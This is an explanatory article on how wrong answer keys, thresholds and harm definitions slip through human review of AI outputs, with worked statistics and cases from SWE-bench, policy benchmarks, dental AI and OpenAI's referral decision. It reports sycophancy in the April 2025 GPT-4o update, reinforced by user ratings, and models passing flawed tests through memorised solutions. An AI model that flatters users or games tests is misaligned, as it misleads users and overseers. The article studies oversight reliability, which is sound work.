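# How errors in reference answers, thresholds and definitions pass through human review of automated outputs

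## How a wrong input gets through a careful review

In human review of automated outputs, people check what an automated system has produced before anyone relies on it. The output may be an answer, an image label, a plan, a log of an AI agent's actions, or a report. Radiologists check the readings of image classifiers, moderators check conversations that a filter has flagged, and AI companies check a new model's behaviour before they release it.

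A reviewer compares a system's output with a standard that somebody has already set, and records a verdict. The standard consists of reference answers (the values that count as correct, also known as ground truth or gold labels), thresholds (cut-offs that separate a pass from a fail, or a case to refer to the police from one to keep on file) and category definitions (the written rules for what counts as harmful, deceptive or correct). Somebody then condenses many verdicts into a summary, usually a rate or a score, and a decision-maker uses it to reach the final judgement, such as that a model is fit for release or that an account needs no further action.

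Most quality control focuses on the reviewer, through training, second opinions and spot checks. But a careful reviewer applies the standard faithfully, so if the standard is wrong, the verdict is wrong too, and nothing in the verdict shows it. An input error is a mistake in the review standard or in the facts that reviewers receive, as opposed to a reviewer's own mistake. A score does not distinguish between the two. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), an expert re-grading of physics benchmarks, had to sort each apparent failure by hand to determine whether the model was wrong, the grader had rejected a right answer, or the problem or its reference solution was defective.

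### A wrong key, a disputed cut-off and a missing category

Wrong answer keys are the most ordinary input error. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) evaluated how language models reason about statistics, using exam questions. Where at most one model had matched the key, a person checked the key against the original exam paper. On one high-school exam, two of the 25 multiple-choice keys were wrong, so a marker who followed the key carefully would have given a perfect student 92%. Auditors have found similar faults in much more prominent tests, including the programming benchmark SWE-bench. The check in *Beyond Accuracy* would miss a wrong key if most models made the same mistake, because the question would just look easy.

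The threshold case is more serious and still disputed. In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had described scenarios of gun violence, and human reviewers examined the case. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that about a dozen employees discussed alerting the police and that management decided against it. The company banned the account but did not tell the police. Months later the user became the prime suspect in a school shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

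OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible because a user may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, O'Leary wrote, the company would refer the same account that it did not refer under the old ones. It is harder to settle whether the old criteria were a mistake at the time or only look like one in hindsight. A lower threshold also means referring people to the police who would never have hurt anyone, and the letter gives no estimate of how many. The question is now before a court because British Columbia has sued the company over its failure to notify the authorities, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

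The clearest case of a definition that leaves out a type of harm is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the review that had let it through. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harms by malicious users. No evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly look for it, although OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but this did not correspond to anything the review measured, and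 OpenAI relied on the measured results and released the update.

### Repeatable is not the same as correct

A second team with the same standard would probably have reached the same verdict on the exam answers, and quite possibly on the model update. Such consistency between repeated reviews is called reliability, whereas validity is how well a result matches what the review was meant to find out. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on data labelling and interviewed ten people who do it. They found that teams mostly judge quality by agreement between annotators, the people who assign the labels. Annotators can agree because they are right or because they have all misread the concept in the same way. Several interviewees knew that high agreement does not imply correctness but pursued it anyway, partly because outsiders expect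 to see it.

Two panels of raters can each be internally consistent and still disagree with each other. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compares two panels from SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers rated on the same scales. Both panels were internally consistent, and a single crowdworker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four. Yet the experts' average barely correlated with the crowd's, at between 0.006 and 0.072. The crowd's scores varied with the news article being summarized and hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary, so they were of little use for comparing systems. Someone applying the usual statistical correction for noisy raters would still have judged both panels sound. Narayanan does not claim that the experts were right, and the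 experts had an advantage in consistency because they saw one another's first-round scores before the second round.

Harvey and colleagues sort annotation problems by source: ignored instructions, ambiguous instructions, too little information in the data, answers that depend on personal values, and annotators who are the wrong sort of people for the task. A definition that is clear but leaves something out fits none of these neatly. It is a failure of content validity, which concerns whether a measurement covers the whole concept or only the part that is easy to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the EU AI Act's list of model capabilities. Hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up, accounted for 61.6% of the relevant coverage, and none of it dealt with evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous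 AI development. People who mark those questions carefully will still learn nothing from them about self-replication.

### Random and systematic error

Two rates describe how well a reviewer sorts outputs. Sensitivity is the share of truly bad outputs that the reviewer flags, and specificity is the share of truly good outputs that the reviewer passes. A reviewer who flags everything has perfect sensitivity and zero specificity, so neither rate means much alone. Whoever runs the review seldom knows which outputs are truly good or bad, so they calculate both rates, and accuracy, against the review standard instead. Accuracy measured against a standard that may itself be wrong is called apparent accuracy.

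*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) makes the standard distinction between random and systematic error. Random error comes from sources such as ambiguous sentences or inconsistent judgements, and it pushes the results in no particular direction. Systematic error pushes them consistently and predictably away from the intended concept.

The difference decides whether more reviewers help. Suppose several people score an output whose correct score is T. The standard they share adds a bias b to every score, and reviewer number i adds a personal slip eᵢ. Each score is then

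xᵢ = T + b + eᵢ

and the average over n reviewers is

T + b + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)/n.

If the slips of n reviewers are independent, average out to zero and have a standard deviation of σ, their average has a typical size of σ/√n. Nine reviewers cut the noise to a third, and a hundred cut it to a tenth. The bias b is in every score, so averaging doesn't reduce it. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, applies the same distinction to debate, a proposed method in which AI systems argue and people answer questions about the argument. Asking often enough overcomes noise in the human answers, but where people are systematically wrong, the procedure has to ask different questions.

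A lower error rate can go with a worse conclusion. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulates a drug trial in which annotators record adverse events and the true effect of the drug is 1.0. The least accurate annotator errs at random, and the trial yields an estimate of 0.62. Two more accurate annotators make systematic errors. One undercounts events among treated patients, which produces an estimate of 0.37 and makes the drug look much safer than it is. The other undercounts events among untreated patients, which produces 1.43. A reader therefore cannot tell from an annotator's accuracy how wrong the conclusion is, or in which direction. The simulation does not show that systematic error always does more damage, because 1.43 is about as far from the truth as the random annotator's 0.62.

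### A worked example with 1,000 outputs

In a hypothetical review of 1,000 outputs, 100 are harmful and 900 are harmless. The written definition of harm leaves out a type of harm found in 40 of the 100 harmful outputs. The reviewer has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, both measured against the written definition.

By that definition there are 60 harmful outputs, and the reviewer flags 90% of them, which is 54. The other 940 count as harmless, including the 40 of the omitted type. The reviewer flags 5% of those 940, which is 47 outputs, made up of 45 truly harmless ones and 2 of the omitted type. The reviewer therefore catches 54 + 2 = 56 of the 100 truly harmful outputs. Anyone who checks the reviewer's work against the definition will report a sensitivity of 90%, but the true sensitivity is 56%.

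Now let three reviewers judge each output independently and go with the majority. A covered case gets its flag if all three flag it or exactly two do:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972.

Measured sensitivity rises to 97.2%, or about 58.3 of the 60 covered cases. For everything outside the definition, the chance of a majority flag is

0.05³ + 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 ≈ 0.007,

so the panel flags about 0.3 of the 40 omitted cases on average, where the single reviewer had flagged 2.

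| | One reviewer | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Covered harmful outputs flagged (of 60) | 54 | 58.3 |
| Omitted harmful outputs flagged (of 40) | 2 | 0.3 |
| All harmful outputs flagged (of 100) | 56 | 58.6 |
| Harmless outputs flagged (of 900) | 45 | 6.5 |
| Missed harmful outputs, by the written definition | 6 | 1.7 |
| Missed harmful outputs, in fact | 44 | 41.4 |
| Apparent accuracy | 94.7% | 99.2% |
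| True accuracy | 91.1% | 95.2% |

The panel cuts false alarms from 45 to between 6 and 7, but it does very little to reduce harm. The number of missed cases that a summary would report drops by almost three quarters, while the number that actually get through drops by about 6%. The panel does worse than one person on the omitted type because majority voting amplifies whatever each voter is more likely to do. It moves a 90% chance of a flag towards 100% and a 5% chance towards zero. As more reviewers were added, the number caught would approach 60 of 100, while apparent accuracy would approach 100%.

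Correcting the figures for reviewer error does not help either. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the standard formula. If a share θ of cases has some property, and reviewers report it with sensitivity s and a false-positive rate α (one minus specificity), the share they report is r = sθ + α(1 − θ), which rearranges to

θ = (r − α)/(s − α).

The single reviewer flagged 101 of 1,000 outputs, so r is 0.101, and the formula gives (0.101 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 0.06. That is exactly the share of outputs that the written definition covers. The true share of harmful outputs is 10%. The correction has removed every trace of the reviewer's slips and left the definition's omission intact. (The raw rate of 10.1% lies closer to the truth, but only because the false alarms happen to make up for the missing category.)

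Real reviewers sometimes notice harm that a definition omits, whereas those in the example flag it no more often than harmless material. A reviewer who flagged all 40 omitted cases and otherwise performed like the first would catch 94 of the 100 harmful outputs. Under the written definition, however, those 40 flags would count as false alarms, and specificity would fall from 95% to 91%. A manager who ranked staff by these figures would place the better reviewer below the first.

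### When the judges share a mistake

The figure of 97.2% assumes that the three reviewers make errors independently. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) states the classical condition for combining imperfect labels, which is that one judge's error must carry no information about another's, given the true label. Reviewers who all get the same difficult cases wrong do not meet this condition, and if their mistakes coincide completely, the majority is right only as often as a single reviewer, 90% of the time. *JABER* (2026), a quality-control method for labels that people and AI systems produce together, starts from this problem. Judges who share training data or evaluation criteria tend to make similar errors, so several verdicts may provide much less evidence than the same number of independent ones, and agreement may reflect either a correct label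 or a shared bias.

A shared error is a mistake that two judges make on the same case, so comparing their answers does not reveal it. A judge can be a person or a machine. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, studied a machine that may have shared its mistakes with the answer key. They asked 51 high-school students to look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once alone and once with a deliberately imperfect AI classifier. The key came from a public repository, and the classifier was trained on other labels from the same repository. If the repository's labels tend to mark diseased knees as healthy, the classifier will learn to make the same mistake. A student who correctly sees the disease is then marked wrong, while one who accepts the classifier's answer is marked right.

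AI help raised the students' accuracy against the repository's key from 60.4% to 65.3%, a statistically significant gain. A radiologist and two trainees then graded the images without seeing the labels, and rated 23 of the 50 too doubtful to call either way. On the remaining 27, AI help raised accuracy against the panel's key only from 78.4% to 80.8%, and the gain was no longer significant. The smaller sample partly explains the loss of significance, since the two estimates of the effect are fairly close (odds ratios of 1.23 and 1.16). The panel's key is also open to doubt, because its members agreed only modestly before they conferred. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.38 on whether a knee was diseased. Still, the students' decisions were the same in both analyses, so a reader's verdict on the AI assistant would have depended on which key the researchers used.

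In the AI-assisted session, the students gave a first diagnosis before they saw the classifier's answer and a final one afterwards. Asking for an independent decision first is one way to keep people thinking for themselves, because seeing a machine's answer encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. This bias also leads people to overlook problems that the machine did not raise.

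### Why this matters for the oversight of AI

Overseeing an AI system means catching harmful behaviour during training, evaluation and deployment. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that this work today "bottoms out in human judgement". Human ratings influence how models are trained, most directly in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. They also inform the evaluations used to decide whether to release a model. An error in what raters look for can therefore affect the model in training and then go unnoticed in the evaluation that should catch it.

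In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) extend this to a future in which AI agents do much of the research on making AI safe. They argue that agents that learn from systematically flawed human supervision will make systematic mistakes that later human review is unlikely to catch. They also warn that even when every piece of evidence is sound, a safety assessment will be overconfident if the pieces rest on the same assumptions and somebody adds them up as though they were independent. A developer may then deploy a model that it should have held back. The argument is about future systems and is not based on a measured error rate.

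The GPT-4o update is a small example of the same loop in a system already in use. Its training added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. The trial with users before the launch relied on the same kind of rating, and the model, having learned to please raters, did well in it.

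## Checking the reference answers

Reference answers come from people, programs and material written for another purpose, and all three sources produce errors. Experts often label the same cases differently. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, cites disagreement of up to 25% in some medical research and about 30% in remote sensing. The causes range from typing errors to careless or deliberate mislabelling. A program that computes the answers repeats its author's mistake in every case that reaches the faulty line.

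A question can have more than one right answer if it leaves out an assumption. One of the problems that physicists re-graded for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* asked for the energy of a magnetic model without stating which of two conventions for spin it used. The energies under the two conventions differ by a factor of four, so an AI model could do the physics correctly and still give an answer that doesn't match the reference.

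Even when a reference answer is correct, the program that compares responses with it can make mistakes. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audited nine public benchmarks that ask a model to apply written rules, such as tax law or a scheduling policy, to individual cases. In one tax task, the scoring program deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as 25,948,713 and rejected it against a reference of $259,487. It also rejected every answer where the reference was zero. Fixing both faults, with the references and responses unchanged, raised the number of accepted answers for each of three models from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91. A fault this large is easy to notice because nobody expects a capable model to fail nine tax questions in ten, but the effects of smaller faults look like ordinary model errors.

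### What a wrong reference does to a measured rate

Foody gives the example of a classifier that sorts 1,000 cases, of which 100 are truly positive (a prevalence of 10%). In a review of AI outputs, a positive case might be a harmful one. The classifier has a sensitivity (called recall in machine learning) of 80% and a specificity of 80%. The reference is more accurate, getting 90% of the positives and 90% of the negatives right.

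Write P for the prevalence, s and c for the classifier's sensitivity and specificity, and sᵣ and cᵣ for those of the reference. If the classifier and the reference make their mistakes independently, then

apparent sensitivity = [P·sᵣ·s + (1 − P)(1 − cᵣ)(1 − c)] / [P·sᵣ + (1 − P)(1 − cᵣ)].

The denominator is the share of cases that the reference marks as positive, rightly or wrongly. The numerator is the share that both the reference and the classifier mark as positive. In the example, the reference marks as positive 90 of the 100 cases that are actually positive and 90 of the 900 that are actually negative, so half of its 180 positives are wrong. The classifier flags 72 of the 90 correctly marked cases and 18 of the 90 wrongly marked ones. Its apparent sensitivity is therefore 90 out of 180, or 50%, although its true sensitivity is 80%.

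The 50% is no evidence of how good this classifier is, because a perfect classifier and a coin toss would both score 50%. The perfect classifier would flag all 90 genuine positives and none of the false ones, and the coin would flag half of each group. Apparent specificity still differs, at about 99% for the perfect classifier, 79% for Foody's and 50% for the coin, but many reports give only the rate at which a system catches the bad cases.

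Most of the distortion arises because positives are rare, so even a small error rate among the many negatives produces a lot of false positives in the reference. If half of the cases were positive, the same classifier and reference would give an apparent sensitivity of 74%. At a prevalence of 1%, they would give 25%. Even a reference that is 98% accurate would give only 71% at a prevalence of 10%, and 40% at 1%. Serious harms are rare among the outputs of most AI systems, so their reviewers tend to work at low prevalence, where the distortion is largest. The reference also distorts the estimate of how common the problem is. Counting its positives in Foody's example would give a prevalence of 18% rather than 10%.

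### When the output and the reference share mistakes

Independent errors make a good classifier look worse, but errors it shares with the reference make it look better. Suppose the reference is still 90% accurate, but the classifier makes every error the reference makes. The classifier then flags all 90 of the reference's false positives, plus the 80 true positives it flagged anyway. Its apparent sensitivity is 170 out of 180, or 94%.

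| | Perfect reference | 90% reference, independent errors | 90% reference, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives according to the reference | 100 | 180 | 180 |
| Of these, flagged by the classifier | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 50% | 94% |
| Apparent specificity | 80% | 79% | 89% |
| Share of flags that the reference confirms | 31% | 35% | 65% |
| Apparent accuracy | 80% | 74% | 90% |

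The classifier is the same in all three columns. In the last column, checking only the cases where the classifier and reference disagree would find none of the reference's 100 mistakes. In a more extreme simulation, Foody scored a classifier with no more skill than a coin toss against a reference with 30% shared error. The classifier scored up to 0.65 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, where a coin toss should score 0 and a perfect classifier 1.

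A test's measured accuracy can be inflated even when it shares only some of the reference's errors. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* contains a constructed example in which the reference misses half of all infections but never gives false positives. If a test with a true sensitivity of 80% makes errors independently of the reference, its measured sensitivity is still 80%. If the test and the reference have a correlation of 0.4 among infected patients, its measured sensitivity rises to 96%.

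Statisticians have formulas that undo the effect of a known error rate in the reference. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, compared two of them. The better one takes the number of cases N, the number F that the classifier flags, the number R that the reference marks as positive, and the number B that the classifier flags although the reference marks them as negative:

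corrected sensitivity = (F·cᵣ − B) / (R − N(1 − cᵣ)).

With independent errors, the numerator equals the number of truly positive cases that the classifier caught, multiplied by sᵣ + cᵣ − 1. The denominator equals the number of all truly positive cases multiplied by the same factor, so the factor cancels. In Foody's example with independent errors, this gives (260 × 0.9 − 170) / (180 − 100) = 64/80, the true sensitivity of 80%. A cell test for precancerous changes had a sensitivity of 65% when doctors judged it against biopsies, but biopsies miss about a quarter of cases, and the corrected figure was 89%.

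The same formula applied to the column with shared errors gives (234 − 90)/80, a sensitivity of 180%. The analyst can see that this is impossible, but a weaker overlap between the errors would produce a wrong figure that looks reasonable. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found that both formulas fail when the errors depend on each other, and that even with independent errors, the better one can give values below 0 or above 100% when the condition is very rare or very common. So the analyst has to know how the reference was produced before choosing a correction. According to *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, independence is a reasonable assumption if, for example, the test and the reference work by different mechanisms.

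### Labels read from the same image

In much of the research on AI and dental X-rays, the test and the reference answers both rely on X-rays. Apical periodontitis is an inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root, and an ordinary X-ray often doesn't show it. In one series of cadaver jaws, where researchers could examine the tissue, readers found 27% of the confirmed disease on a single digital X-ray and 89% on a cone-beam CT scan, which is a three-dimensional X-ray.

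Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, checked where the labels came from in 44 studies of AI systems that detect apical periodontitis. In 33 studies, the label was a person's reading of the same image the model received. Six used an independent reference suited to detecting disease at the time of the image, two used the later outcome of treatment, two used a mixture, and one did not make the origin of its labels clear. None of the 11 studies that gave the model a three-dimensional scan had a reference independent of the scan. The 44 studies are not a systematic sample of the field, so the proportions describe only this set.

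When a lesion is invisible in the image, the reader and the model both miss it, and the reader's label then counts the model's miss as correct. Hiding the model's answer from the reader doesn't prevent this, because both rely on the same image. Adding a second reader of that image doesn't solve the problem either, although readers also disagree with each other. Two specialists who read 1,717 X-rays disagreed on 22% of the teeth.

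One commercial product family had very different sensitivities in two evaluations that used different reference answers. Its sensitivity was 92.3% when the reference was an expert's and a trainee's reading of the same 20 X-rays. It was 47.9% on 339 teeth when the reference was cone-beam scans that two specialists had read without seeing the product's results, while clinicians reached 65.3%. A buyer who saw only the first figure could not have predicted the second. The evaluations also differed in sample, design and patients, so the choice of reference cannot explain the whole gap.

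Alkhattab and Bokhary also calculate what a typical reported figure would mean if a model only reproduced its readers' labels. If the model had a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%, both measured against labels that catch 27% of the disease, it would flag 90% of the disease that the readers saw and 2% of the disease that they missed. Its sensitivity to the disease itself would therefore be 0.90 × 0.27 + 0.02 × 0.73, or about 26%. This result describes one scenario and can't be used to correct reported figures. A model may do better by picking up traces that readers overlook, or worse by flagging even less of the disease that they missed. Nobody can tell which from a study whose only labels are the readers' own.

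### SWE-bench: 500 approved tasks

A reference can also fail after a review that looks thorough. SWE-bench (2023) tests whether a model can change code to resolve a bug report or feature request from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The reference is a set of tests taken from the change that the project's developers made. The model does not see the tests, and it succeeds only if its code passes all of them. But the developers wrote many of these tests to check their own fix, not to judge someone else's.

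OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove the unfair tasks. OpenAI hired 93 software developers, who first had to pass an entry test. Each of 1,699 tasks received independent ratings from three developers, and OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three saw a serious problem. The developers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions, and the review removed 68.3% of the tasks in total. OpenAI chose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest, and scores on the benchmark became standard in announcements of new models.

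In February 2026 OpenAI re-examined 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Its o3 model had failed to solve these 138 consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they raised. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of the 138 were materially flawed. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The true share may be higher, because the audit left out the other 362 tasks, but the audit does not show that 59% of the benchmark is flawed.

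In about 49 of the flawed tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need. One task was to show type hints in a diagram, and its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the task description. A programmer who solved the problem with a differently named function would fail. In about 26 other tasks, the tests checked for things that the task description did not include. For example, the developers of a mathematics library had fixed three faults together, and the tests covered all three, but the task description included only one.

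A likely reason the 2024 reviewers missed such faults is that a test can look reasonable until somebody writes a correct solution that fails it. Correct solutions were scarce then, since GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks with the best set-up OpenAI tried. By 2026, models often implemented the described fix correctly but failed the tests for the other two fixes.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the software version that had introduced the parameter, so the model had evidently learned about the change in training. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. A faulty test therefore passed a model that had memorized the developers' solution, even though it failed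 a model that solved the problem as stated. As with the shared errors in Foody's example, the tests and the output contain the same arbitrary detail because both got it from the same source.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which it then audited. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. A review led by AI agents judged 200 of these to be broken, and a separate review led by human engineers judged 249 to be broken. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and withdraws OpenAI's recommendation.

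Some tests in SWE-Bench Pro reject correct solutions, while others check so little that an incomplete fix passes. The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so at least ten points of that score must come from broken tasks. Removing the broken tasks could raise or lower a model's score.

### Rules that did not reach the answer key

The policy benchmarks that Xiao and Cai audited, and the errors in them, are closer to office work. One benchmark, RuleArena Tax, includes a form on which the taxpayer must subtract one line from another and enter zero if the result is negative. In one case the subtraction gives 7,102 − 8,192 = −1,090. The program that produced the reference answers kept the negative number and calculated a refund of $387. With zero entered, as the form requires, the taxpayer owes $703.

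Restoring the zero floor changed 27 of the 300 reference answers. Xiao and Cai then rescored three models' existing answers. The number accepted rose from 209 to 224 for Haiku 5.5, from 241 to 261 for GPT6 Luna and from 195 to 220 for Gemma 4 31B. Of the 61 newly accepted answers, 48 had applied the zero floor explicitly. The order of the models stayed the same, but Haiku's lead over Gemma shrank from 14 answers to four. Another part of the benchmark, which analyses the individual rules, had already applied the floor correctly, so comparing the two parts would have exposed the error.

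In WorkArena++, a benchmark of office tasks, an agent has to schedule requests with gaps of at most one hour between them, but the program that checks the schedule allows gaps of up to 24 hours. The checker accepted a schedule with a two-hour gap when Xiao and Cai tested it. They used constructed schedules and did not measure how often real agents benefit from the mistake.

Two errors can also cancel out. In DeonticBench, a reference program calculates the tax of Alice, who supports her father Bob. The law grants a $2,000 exemption for each of them. The program counts Bob twice and omits Alice, so it still gets the correct total of $4,000. A reviewer who checks only the final answer will miss both errors. If a reviewer removes the double count without noticing the omission, the exemption falls to $2,000 and the tax changes. The errors matter even while the answer is right, because DeonticBench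 also released these programs for training models.

Rerunning a program does not test whether it is correct. When Xiao and Cai reran the code for OpenExempt, a benchmark on bankruptcy law, they reproduced the published values, including some that contradicted other parts of the benchmark. Looking for identical questions with different answers is a more useful check. In PolicyGuardBench, where the question is whether an agent has violated a policy, they found 279 groups of identical inputs with conflicting labels, 780 records in all. No consistent reviewer could agree with all of these labels. The check does not show which label is wrong, but it takes little work and no expertise in the subject.

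Xiao and Cai chose their benchmarks and many of their cases deliberately, so their findings can't be used to estimate how common errors are in such benchmarks generally. They also rejected one proposed correction as a false alarm after rereading the source, which shows that an auditor's objections need checking as much as the reference answers do.

### Wrong answers supplied as solved steps

Benchmarks sometimes reuse reference answers as inputs. OpenExempt is a benchmark on how much of a debtor's property the law protects from creditors, and its later tasks include the answers to earlier ones as solved steps. In one of these steps, an exemption can protect at most $4,450 of a car worth $8,200, but the benchmark's final answer uses the same exemption to protect the whole car. The program that produced the steps had applied each exemption only once, even where the benchmark's annotations allowed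 it to be claimed twice.

To test whether this affects later decisions, Xiao and Cai asked three models to find, for each of 69 cases, the smallest value that must remain unprotected. They added assumptions about who owned what and which exemptions applied, so that each case had a definite answer. Each model answered each case once with the original steps, once with recomputed steps and once with no steps.

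| Correct answers out of 69 | Original steps | Recomputed steps | No steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 50 | 68 | 69 |
| GPT6 Luna | 66 | 68 | 69 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 65 | 64 | 69 |

Haiku failed 19 cases with the original steps. Sixteen of these were among the 19 cases that Xiao and Cai had identified before the experiment as ones where a model would get a different answer if it trusted the original figures as upper limits. The other two models mostly worked around the wrong figures. With only one answer per case, differences of one or two between conditions may be chance. Luna's only new failure with the recomputed steps was a correct answer in the wrong format.

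All three models did best with no help. They could already do the task, and people may behave differently. Still, anyone who prepares a case file for reviewers faces the same choice, and it is better to leave out an unverified intermediate figure if the reviewers can work it out themselves.

### How far scores and rankings move

The physics re-grading gives an idea of how much these errors can affect a score. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* examined 152 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed on three benchmarks that draw on published exercises and exams. The grader was at fault in 91 cases and the question or reference answer in 57, which leaves only four real mistakes by the model. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6·P/18, which is the same number. Because the paper examined only apparent failures, these figures don't show what share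 of all the benchmark questions are faulty.

The most informative comparison is on CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter theory. The auditors repaired 29 problems, dropped one, and graded answers the same way before and after. GPT-5.6-Sol's average score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Its score on the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but the auditors removed 86 of those 202 questions, so the second score comes from a much smaller test.

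A medical audit suggests the opposite, at least for rankings. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested twelve models on 3,076 exam questions, then had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit the answer keys for 612 of them. The audited questions were the 107 that all twelve models had missed, 445 on which the four best models disagreed, and 60 that every model had answered correctly. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, re-examined each objection, and 125 objections stood. The auditor judged 22 of those keys to be wrong and 3 out of date, while the other 100 were ambiguous or had an equally defensible alternative.

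Removing all 125 questions raised every model's score by two to three points. The order of the models stayed the same, except that one of two tied models moved slightly ahead of the other. One would expect this if a fault affected all models alike, because a question that every model misses lowers every score by the same amount. No clinician has ruled on the 125 objections, and the auditor may make the same mistakes as the models it was checking. None of the objections that stood concerned the 60 questions that every model had got right.

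A stable ranking is reassuring for some uses of a score but not others. Someone choosing between two models can tolerate faults that affect both equally, but has to check that they do. For example, repairing the decimal-point fault moved GPT6 Luna from first place to last among the three models that Xiao and Cai tested. When a decision depends on the level of a score, a stable ranking doesn't help. OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several measures of whether a model could act autonomously to a risky degree. Tests that reject correct solutions make a model look less capable, and therefore less risky, than it is, and OpenAI gave this as a reason for repairing the benchmark in 2024.

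### Where a second answer can come from

The most valuable check is a reference from a source that does not rely on the information the system under test received. In the dental studies, this means a scan or a tissue sample instead of another look at the X-ray. For an AI agent's report that it has completed a task, it could mean the records of the system the agent worked on. Such a source costs more and still has errors; cone-beam scans, for example, miss about a tenth of the disease. But it need not cover every case. Alkhattab and Bokhary recommend verifying a subsample, chosen by a known rule, and using the results to correct the overall estimate. Where even that is impossible, they recommend that researchers describe their results as agreement with expert readers, not as detection of disease.

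If no independent source exists, somebody can derive the answer again from the question, by a separate route and without seeing the first answer. The physics auditors had to do this for CritPt, a benchmark whose official solutions they could not obtain. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% against the auditors' solutions on the 56 problems they covered, before any questions were repaired. Its published score on all 70 problems was 32.3%. The two scores come from different sets of problems and different grading procedures, so the gap does not measure errors in the official key, but it is large enough to make the published score doubtful. Xiao and Cai also checked the answers for their own bankruptcy experiment this way, and two separate calculations agreed on all 69 before they showed a model any of the cases.

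Deriving a reference answer a second time catches arithmetic slips, faulty programs and misread rules, but not gaps in the source material, such as an incomplete policy or an uninformative X-ray.

The easiest measure is to record the origin of each value: who or what produced it, from which source and version, and with what information. For a threshold or a rule, the record should include the passage that justifies it. If a note next to the 24-hour limit in WorkArena++ had cited the scheduling manual, any reader could have seen that the manual requires one hour. Such a record doesn't correct errors by itself, but a reviewer can use it to judge whether the reference and the output could share a mistake, which is impossible from the scores alone. Alkhattab and Bokhary found no measure of label quality in 27 of the 44 dental studies, neither sensitivity nor a coefficient of agreement between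 the labellers. One study used a public collection of X-rays whose creators had not disclosed who labelled the images or how.

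## Setting the thresholds that decide what gets reviewed

Reviews use two kinds of threshold. A routing cut-off determines which outputs a person reviews, usually based on a score from an automated filter. A pass mark then determines the result, such as whether an output is acceptable or whether a finding leads to a police referral or a note on file.

A wrong pass mark is at least visible. Anyone who knew the scheduling manual could have objected to WorkArena++ checking a one-hour limit as 24 hours. OpenAI's staff could argue about alerting the police because a filter had flagged the account for them. But if a routing cut-off is wrong, reviewers never see the bad outputs it misses, and they can't tell from their queue whether the filter missed none or thousands.

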